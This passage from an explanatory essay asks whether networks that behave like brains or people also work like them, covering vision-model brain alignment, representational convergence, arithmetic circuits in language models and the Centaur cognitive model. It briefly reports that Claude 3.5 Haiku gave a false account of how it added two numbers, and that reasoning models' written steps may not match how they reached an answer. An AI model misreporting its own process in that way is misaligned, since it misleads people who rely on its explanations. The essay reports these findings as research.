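Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real systems are minimal. They speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because these save energy. Experiments by Braun and colleagues suggest that noise may be another reason. When they added noise to the weights of their digit networks, the networks with idle units lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicate units lost accuracy more slowly than those with idle units, because the noise partly averaged out across the copies. Connections between neurons are noisy too, so a brain might benefit from avoiding idle neurons. Duplicates are a smaller problem for the theorems, which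 count identical units as one.

There is also evidence that brains are not minimal. Neuroscientists have found in several species that the activity a familiar stimulus produces can drift over time while the animal's perception and behaviour stay stable. Braun and colleagues reproduced this in their linear networks by letting the weights vary among settings that gave the same outputs. A decoder trained on the early activity soon failed. In a minimal nonlinear network that kept computing the same function, units could do little more than exchange roles or rescale their activity. If drift in brains involves more than that, two states of the same brain a few weeks apart are not aligned unit by unit.

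For large artificial models, Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m is often a moderate or large share of a layer's width. They argue that the extra units in larger language models must be doing useful work, because these models keep getting better at predicting text as they grow, given more data and computing power as well. That is reasonable, but m is the smallest number of units with which any network of the same design could reach the same error. A model might use all 3,072 units in a layer for something a better arrangement could do with 500. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring m by removing units or training narrower models. If a model with half as many units in a layer could match the original's error, the theorem would guarantee a match for no more than half of the original's units.

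### The same picture drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of networks that behave alike but work differently. Each network draws a picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input it can receive, and the researchers can also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

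One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the software altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The second network had the same layers but started from random weights, and its picture looks identical to the original.

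In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units correspond to the skull's overall shape and others to its eyes, nose or mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains many more, most of them irregular patches, and symmetry doesn't appear until the output. Changing some single weights in the bred network made the mouth open wider or one eye wink, while changing any single weight in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that made no sense.

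The trained network's units might have looked disorderly only because it stored the same features in a mixed form, such as x + y and x − y. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking at the activity along different axes and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the difference remained. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly, where a copy trained by gradient descent draws almost the same picture with a much less regular representation.

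These pairs fail several of the second theorem's conditions, so they don't contradict it, even though the networks in each pair have the same layers and almost the same output for every input. The bred networks combine units that apply different functions, such as sines and bell curves, while the proofs cover ReLU and softplus. A ReLU network trained on the skull was just as disorderly, but nobody bred a ReLU network to compare it with. Both skull networks also have more units than they need. To make the bred network's layers line up, the researchers added units that only pass values along, and the trained copy filled the same space with patterns that the bred network does not need. Finally, the networks have so many layers that even a slight difference in output greatly weakens the theorem's guarantee.

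The skull networks cast doubt on how often trained networks meet the theorems' conditions, though they don't refute the theorems. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradient descent on the bred network's original, compact layout, and it failed to reproduce the skull. A small solution existed, but training found a solution only in a larger network. If that is common, spare units help make learning possible and trained networks will seldom be minimal, but a few small picture networks can't show how common it is.

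Learning could also produce one of the exceptions to the second theorem. These exceptions require special relations among the weights, which weights picked at random have no chance of satisfying. Training doesn't pick weights at random, however. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, but they haven't proved that it doesn't.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) traces the difference between the skulls to what each search rewarded. Picbreeder's visitors wanted offspring that varied in interesting ways, so the breeding favoured networks in which small changes had meaningful effects. Gradient descent rewarded only a close match to the picture. In effect, the bred network had the harder task of drawing the skull while being a good starting point for other pictures.

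That fits the contravariance principle better than the identical pictures suggest. The two skull networks behave alike only as long as neither has to learn anything else. Networks trained on something new often lose what they had learned, and the bred kind resists this better. A system that behaves like a person for months has to keep learning without forgetting, so a fair comparison would include that ability. On that broader task the two networks behave differently, so they are no longer an example of different structures producing the same behaviour.

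## Whether more capable networks resemble brains more closely

If the contravariance principle holds for real networks, artificial vision systems should become more like animal brains as they get better at hard visual tasks. Neuroscientists can check this by showing a network and an animal the same pictures and comparing their responses. For several years, better networks were also more brain-like. Newer networks recognise objects even better, but on several measures they have stopped becoming more brain-like, and on some they are becoming less so.

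### How to compare a network with a brain

The most common way to compare a network with a brain is to fit a linear map between them. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings of monkeys' responses to 2,560 pictures at 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the responses to 90% of the pictures, then used it to predict the responses to the other 10%. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

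Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure how much a network's responses differ between each pair of pictures, do the same for a brain region, and correlate the two sets of differences.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose a brain region has one neuron for an object's height and one for its brightness, and each neuron's activity is either 1 or −1. A network has two matching units, but the activity of its brightness unit is three times as large.

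| The two objects differ in | Distance between responses in the brain | Distance between responses in the network |
|---|---|---|
| height only | 2 | 2 |
| brightness only | 2 | 6 |
| both | 2.83 | 6.32 |

A linear map predicts the brain perfectly, because it can divide the brightness unit's activity by three. Although the brain and the network contain the same information, the correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.56.

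A linear map can also ignore most of a network, because a weighted sum of thousands of units may pick out the small part of the activity that resembles the brain, even if nothing in the brain corresponds to the rest. Similarity analysis counts all the activity, including any that the network never uses. Both methods can give a high score when the network and the brain respond to different features that occur together in the test pictures. For example, if most of the animals in the pictures are standing on grass, a network that responds only to green will seem to match a brain region that responds to animals.

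### Early evidence that better networks fit brains better

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons in the inferior temporal cortex do. The networks that recognised objects best also matched the neurons best. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) note in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that, in the same work, a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained to predict the neurons' responses. This suggested that the task of recognising objects had shaped that part of the brain.

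Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language in 2021. The better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its activity fitted recordings from the brain's language areas. Gokce and Schrimpf also cite a 2023 study by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth as evidence that larger language models predict brain scans better.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of the world. They expected brains to share part of this model, because brains and networks both have to find the structure underlying the images and sounds they receive.

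"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The first applies the contravariance principle: the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

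Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar and the ten whose captions a language model treated as most similar, then counted how many pictures were on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two pictures in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

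They also pointed out that no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so models that learn from pictures and models that learn from text can't learn exactly the same information. If networks are becoming more alike, that may be partly because engineers favour similar designs and often try to build systems that imitate people.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance. Wide layers also raise some similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

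Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then measuring how much similarity remained. The correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the test that counts shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

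*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other vehicle, so two models can agree because the set contains no closer match. In a much larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the overlap between the two kinds of model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used pictures, or both used text, still agreed in larger sets. Vision and language models also still agreed when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. So vision and language models seem to share broad categories, such as vehicles, but arrange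 the members of each category differently.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to how strict the tests are. The ten nearest neighbours lie much closer together in a larger set, so the same test then requires finer agreement. The researchers also found that the correction for chance can remove a trend because of how it treats the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. It therefore remains open whether networks are converging in their overall arrangement.

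*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks also share a larger-scale structure, which it measures by joining all the items with the shortest possible set of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour test.

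Some of the similarity may come from how networks are built rather than from what they learn about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Their average similarity was 0.612 after training, but models with random weights scored 0.864. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design and inputs. The trained models were most alike in how they represented a problem before reaching a decision, and less alike in how they got from there to an answer.

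### Larger networks and brain recordings

Networks could become more like each other without becoming more like brains. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger, more competent and more thoroughly trained models will match brains better if brains share the representation that networks are approaching.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested a similar prediction for vision. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, and compared them with brain scans of eight people who had each seen 10,000 scenes, and with faster magnetic recordings of four people. In the largest network, training raised the average fit to the scans from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages include many brain locations that respond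 weakly to pictures, and the best location reached 0.45.

Networks trained on photographs of people's everyday surroundings matched brains better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. Among four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the larger ones also matched brains better.

| Parameters | Average fit to brain scans |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
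| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each network is about four times as large as the one before, but the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.002. This looks like the beginning of a plateau.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a clearer plateau with over 600 networks of several designs. As well as measuring the fit to neurons, they tested behaviour by checking whether networks confused the same objects as primates did in 240 pictures. With C standing for the computing used in training, in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations, these curves fitted their results:

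behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C<sup>−0.06</sup>

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C<sup>−0.16</sup>

The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score of 1, while the neural curve never rises above 0.48. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern. If the curves are right, more computing power will keep making these networks behave more like primates without making their activity much more like a primate brain's.

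The evidence for the plateau is stronger than the evidence that behaviour approaches a perfect match. With an exponent of −0.06, halving the remaining behavioural mismatch takes roughly 100,000 times as much computing (2<sup>1/0.06</sup>). Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold far outside the range they tested. The behavioural test also covers only a small part of primate behaviour, since it measures whether models confuse the same objects as primates do in 240 pictures.

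Linsley and colleagues found a decline as well as a plateau in how closely networks match the brain. They used Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with brains. The fit to the inferior temporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, then got worse among more accurate networks. At about 70% accuracy, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

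They found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of published networks on other recordings from monkeys. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data predicted how well the less accurate networks fitted the neurons, but neither predicted the fit of the more accurate ones, and the number of parameters and the type of architecture didn't either.

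The two studies' results may differ because Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks under controlled conditions, while Linsley and colleagues used published networks trained in many different ways. But neither study found that the most capable networks kept getting closer to the brain.

### Right answers from different features

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use visual clues that primates don't. To test this, they used data from an online game, ClickMe, in which people teach a virtual student to recognise objects by marking the important parts of a picture. They compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to resist tiny, misleading changes to its input matched people best, explaining about half of the variation in their marks. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds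 or watermarks in the photographs.

The University of Glasgow's *Developing an AI that 'thinks' like humans* (2021) describes how psychologists there tested whether people and networks use the same parts of a face. They generated random 3D faces and asked people to rate how closely each resembled four people they knew. They used the ratings to work out which features people had relied on, then did the same for networks. One network could correctly classify 2,000 identities, but the face that drove its responses was a heavy caricature, so it was using very different information from people. Philippe Schyns, who led the work, warned that such a network could seem to work as people do and then fail in new situations.

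Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures systematically in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces almost the same activity in a network as a different, natural input. If a network stage recorded only average colour, a plain green square would be a metamer of a photograph of a lawn. Feather and colleagues made metamers by repeatedly adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a real picture did. Every later stage then matched too, so the network gave the same answer for both inputs.

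People tried to sort these metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They recognised most of the metamers made from early stages of the networks, but their accuracy was close to chance on those made from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The same pattern appeared with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, two networks trained to recognise spoken words, and networks that learned without labels. Training networks to resist misleading changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

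Three of the vision networks Feather and colleagues tested ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, yet people still struggled to recognise the metamers made from these networks. Across 26 networks, how well a network matched activity in each visual area did not reliably predict how well people could recognise its metamers.

Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard vision network's metamers either. This counts against the idea that capable networks all learn the same representation, since each seems to ignore different things. People might have individual quirks too, but nobody can record enough of a person's brain activity to make metamers for that person. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design can greatly reduce a network's quirks, so they aren't an unavoidable result of learning to recognise things.

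Metamers also reveal a difference in behaviour. A network that identifies noise as a particular object is not behaving as a person would, even if it labels ordinary photographs correctly. These networks behave like people over a limited range of pictures, and their internal differences show up in behaviour outside it, so they are not clear examples of human-like behaviour produced by a different internal structure.

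### Patterns across brain regions

Networks can match individual brain regions well without matching the relations between them. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With a linear fit, the best models predicted activity in most regions of a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain did. Several models with quite different designs and training performed about equally well.

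Höfling and colleagues then compared each region of one person's brain with every visual region of another person's. The first visual area, for instance, resembled some areas more than others, and this pattern was much the same from person to person. They argued that a model of the first visual area should have the same pattern. A model that fits the later areas just as well may be useful for predicting brain activity, but it probably doesn't work the way the first visual area does.

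None of the models reproduced the patterns of relationships between brain regions as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learns from video without labels, had the highest overall scores on the usual measures but reproduced these patterns poorly for most regions. Its linear fit to early areas was similar to its fit to later ones. Models with nearly the same scores on the usual measures differed in how well they reproduced the relationships between regions.

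### Whether the measures or the tasks are to blame

Defenders of convergence can argue that the measures are faulty. A plateau in linear fit might partly reflect the method, since Höfling and colleagues found that the best models already scored as well on it as another person's brain did. But stricter tests have mostly found less similarity. The ClickMe results and the metamers don't depend on brain recordings, and problems with linear fit can't easily explain why newer networks use different parts of a picture than people do.

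A better objection is that the networks' tasks are too narrow. People use vision to walk, catch things and recognise their friends, while most of these networks learned mainly from still photographs. Labelling photographs may be so easy that a network can do it in ways unlike the brain's. Raugel and colleagues' results suggest that the right experience helps. Höfling and colleagues included models trained on video, 3D scenes and pictures paired with text. These still didn't reproduce the brain's patterns, but none had learned anything close to the full range of what people do with their eyes. Nobody has yet tested whether learning that range would force a network to work more like a brain.

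Once a network recognises objects more accurately than people can, further gains may lead it away from the human solution. The human visual system cannot reach that accuracy, so the contravariance principle gives no reason to expect the network to resemble it. However, only four of the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested were that accurate, so this explains at most the end of the decline.

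Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to use the parts of pictures that people had marked. This made the networks' decisions more human-like and improved their fit to neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. So artificial networks can develop more human-like vision, despite the earlier mismatch. But these networks needed guidance from people to do so, which suggests that a network can score high on object recognition without human-like vision.

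Even a perfect linear fit would show only that two systems hold the same information, not that they use the same procedure. The carrying and counting machines, for example, both start with 47 and 38 and end with 85. A simple linear map could translate one machine's contents into the other's at the start and the end, but researchers would have to compare the steps in between to find out that one carries and the other counts.

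Raugel and colleagues compared the order of processing. The first layers of their network best matched the brain's earliest responses to a picture, and the last layers matched later ones. This is some evidence that the network and the brain share a sequence, but only a coarse one, since many ways of recognising an object would start with edges and colours and combine them later. Two systems could follow that sequence and still identify objects by quite different clues, such as the watermarks some networks relied on.

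## Whether language models that act like people work like people

Language models match human behaviour over a much wider range than vision networks do, and researchers can inspect the steps that lead to a model's answers. Addition is a good first test because very different methods, such as carrying and counting, give the same sums.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The units inside a language model are hard to interpret because most have several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They recorded which features activated which others, then tested the resulting diagrams by suppressing or swapping features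 in the original model.

For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side.

| | Path for rough size | Path for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from the question | one number is near 36 and the other near 60 | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| What it produces | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the rough path is off by less than 5. If it had produced 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is the wrong answer.

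When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had carried the 1, as children learn to do at school. They traced that conversation and found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process. The two paths are evidence of a non-human method, but the false explanation isn't, because people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer.

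The model and people who add by carrying have both memorised the sums of single digits. People using the school method, however, must finish the units column before the tens column, because they may have to carry a 1. The model estimates the whole sum while it works out the last digit. In Pylyshyn's terms, the two share a basic operation but use it in different procedures, so they are not strongly equivalent.

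This picture is simplified. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

### Partial rules and circles

Other models also add without carrying in the ordinary way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J. They concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a set of partial rules that each make some answers more likely.

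In Llama 3 8B, for example, one unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. It is active for 226 − 68, but it can't identify the answer alone. Suppose a second unit raises the probability of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 130 and 165. Then 148, 160 and 168 each get a boost from two of the three units, while the correct answer, 158, gets a boost from all three.

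The researchers found that about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the later layers to produce correct answers. They could match 91% of the most important units to a recognisable rule. Each rule covers many sums, so the model is not using a lookup table, but it also does not follow a single procedure that works through a sum in order.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" A person might count through the months or picture them in a circle. The model's internal patterns for the months also form a circle, but it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle. The same 28 units do the addition for numbers, days and months. A researcher who found only the circle might have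 guessed the wrong procedure, so a human-like representation is weak evidence that a model uses it as a person would.

The addition itself uses other circles, which Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains for a general reader. Goodfire is a company that studies the insides of AI models. Each circle records the remainder when a number is divided by a fixed amount, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100, and the model adds the remainders separately. For 6 + 8:

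| Circle | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

If the model used only the largest circle, in the last row, it could confuse 14 with 13 or 15, because neighbouring numbers lie so close together there. The smaller circles probably help to separate them. Goodfire thinks the model reuses one mechanism for numbers and months because it has a limited number of parameters. The size of Block's table made this pressure towards reusable parts plausible, and here it has produced a part that no person is known to use.

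Researchers don't agree on how these findings fit together. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models add by rotating numbers along a helix, like the hands of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues regard such patterns as only part of a more complicated mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find loose heuristics where others find more orderly, digit-by-digit processing. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models do track carrying, but as a continuous quantity that they round to a digit, with some noise. If that is right, models add more like schoolchildren than the two-path diagram suggests, though only at a coarse level of description.

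### Competence without the human method

A language model, like Block's Martians, could be competent without using the human method. It is less clear whether its partial rules amount to a general ability or a collection of tricks that work only on familiar questions.

Some evidence suggests that the model has a general ability to add. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text that contained no sums, such as a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and a reader can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

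Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, computer code and word problems. A small set of units was important in all three formats. When a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, the researchers copied the activity of these shared units from the correct attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the units help to produce the final answer, so copying their activity may simply have copied the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models process all three formats the same way in the last stage, but weaker evidence that they understand each format equally well.

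Levesque's test for real addition was whether a method extends to longer sums. The experiments on Llama provide little evidence on this, because they mostly used numbers below 1,000, which those models read as single tokens. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before answering, and can carry digits in writing as a child does. If each written digit affects the next step, the model and the child share a procedure at the level of written steps, whatever happens inside the model between one digit and the next. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and Richardson and colleagues call them a partial and unreliable record. The models in all these arithmetic studies date from 2024 or earlier, and today's much stronger models may add differently.

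### A model trained on ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original ones, and trained these on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 experiments, all written out as text. This came closer to training a model specifically to think like a participant, which nobody did with Claude or Llama.

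One experiment in which Centaur has to predict people's choices is the two-step task. A participant chooses between two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival, the participant chooses between two aliens, one of whom may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. A simple learner picks the same ship again, because it led to a reward. A planner picks the other ship, because that one usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Some people behave like the simple learner, some like the planner, and others mix the two strategies.

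The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen, and on new experiments. They scored it by the probability it gave to each choice a person made. The table converts the average scores into typical probabilities, and compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for each task.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
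|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options, three instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The kind of task, logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. When it played the two-step task by itself, it also produced the same spread of simple learners, planners and mixtures of the two as people do. It fit people's logical reasoning poorly in absolute terms, so those results show only that the training improved the fit.

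Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans. In scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama did. In scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was on average 0.007 higher than Llama's, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in any single layer. They made these predictions with a fitted linear map, which has the same weakness here as it has for vision. A person and a model that follow the same game will register choices and rewards at the same moments, and this may be enough for the model's activity to predict the person's.

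Centaur also predicted how long people took to respond. Binz and colleagues relied on Hick's law, the regularity that people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. In their statistical model, Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that this uncertainty comes directly from the probabilities Centaur gives to the choices, so it adds no new evidence about the process behind those choices. The objection is right, and nobody measured how long Centaur itself took to respond.

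### What happens when the instructions change

If Centaur predicted choices by doing the tasks as people do, it should need to know what the task is. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised the suspicion that it doesn't. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this suspicion more severely by making three kinds of changes to the text of the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best.

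| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the psychologists' models |
|---|---|
| The record of each round, with no instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The same record, with an instruction always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the list of previous choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. But Centaur fitted people's choices significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the three altered versions, so it did use the instructions.

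The first two results are less damaging than they look. A record of the rounds often reveals the task, because it describes the options and the points each one earned. Centaur was also trained to predict what people did, so if the record shows participants pressing other keys, it should ignore an instruction always to press J. The third result is more troubling, since nobody could work out a gardening task from a string of letters. Even there, Centaur exploits human habits. The experiment therefore shows that Centaur can predict choices without doing the task, so its predictions are not enough to show what procedure it uses.

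Tests of memory give clearer evidence of a difference. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated a list of 256 digits perfectly, while most people manage about seven. He also found that it would respond accurately in one millisecond if asked to. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the model's lack of even basic human limits. A transformer has access to every digit in its input, so it doesn't need to hold them in a small memory. Centaur had learned to predict how well people remember the lists in its training data without acquiring the memory limit that causes their performance, and the difference appeared as soon as the lists grew longer.

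Richardson and colleagues add that Rmus and colleagues compared both Centaur and AI agents with people. Centaur behaved more like people than the agents did, but was still distinguishable from people. Training a model directly on measures of process made it more human-like on the training tasks, but only slightly more so on new ones.

### Functional and structural models

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* generalises from cases like this by distinguishing functional models, which reproduce what a mind does, from structural models, which also reproduce how the mind does it. The distinction is part of LAPITHS, a framework for judging claims that an AI system is human-like. An aeroplane is a functional model of a bird, because it flies but uses a different mechanism. Most models fall between the two extremes.

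The framework turns this distinction into a score. For the two-step task, it lists four features of human cognition proposed in psychological theories: people adjust their estimates after each reward, use the chances of reaching each planet to plan, hold information between the two choices, and can hold only three or four items at once. Centaur gets credit only for holding information between the two choices, which has a weight of one sixth, so its structural score is 0.17 out of 1. Its score for matching human behaviour is 0.96.

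Centaur's low score partly reflects the framework's scoring rules. Centaur fails the first requirement because its parameters stay fixed during the task, and the second because its design contains no explicit table of the planets' chances. Neither judgement is based on examining its internal activity. A transformer can keep a running estimate in that activity as it reads, without changing any parameters, and Llama's units for addition show that training can create a procedure that nobody designed. The finding that Centaur lacks a memory limit is better supported, because Bowers's tests confirm it.

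In the same work, the researchers tried to show that models without Centaur's training could fit people's choices about as well. They gave GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Maverick and three other models a file of information about the two-step task. Llama 4 Maverick did best, assigning people's choices a typical probability of 58%, against Centaur's 60%. But when the researchers removed information about the current round's reward from the file, its result fell to 51%, barely above guessing. Most of the apparent match therefore depended on that information, and the comparison does little to show whether Centaur's training was necessary.

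Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step, and they show how it can help even if it works differently from a person. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. In the cases where the rule failed, the researchers found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. A new rule that combined the two considerations fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a person can read and understand it.

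*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues later extended this method by repeatedly refining a simple model until it predicts almost as well as Centaur. This is a good answer to the complaint that Centaur explains nothing, and it doesn't require Centaur to share any structure with people. The simple model is the hypothesis about how people think, and Centaur is used to measure how predictable they are.

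### Human-like steps, and where they come from

Some findings point to shared structure. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. It also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

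The same model plans ahead when it writes verse. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different final word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

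These steps could have come from imitating people or from the demands of the task. Published text includes many finished poems but seldom records which word the poet thought of first, so a model can't simply copy a poet's planning. Richardson and colleagues raise this lack of records as a criticism, because models learn from the products of thought and rarely from abandoned attempts. Textbooks do explain how to carry in addition, but the model learned to repeat that explanation without following it.

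The demands of the task could plausibly explain both kinds of hidden step. A language model writes one token at a time and can't revise, so it may reach the end of the line with no suitable rhyme unless it prepares one. A poet who can cross out the line has less need to plan. The intermediate step through Texas saves memory. To answer ten questions about each city's state for 1,000 cities, a system could store 10,000 answers, or it could store each city's state and ten facts about each of the 50 states, for a total of 1,500 items. Limited storage is therefore a reason for a machine to use the intermediate step, whether or not people do.

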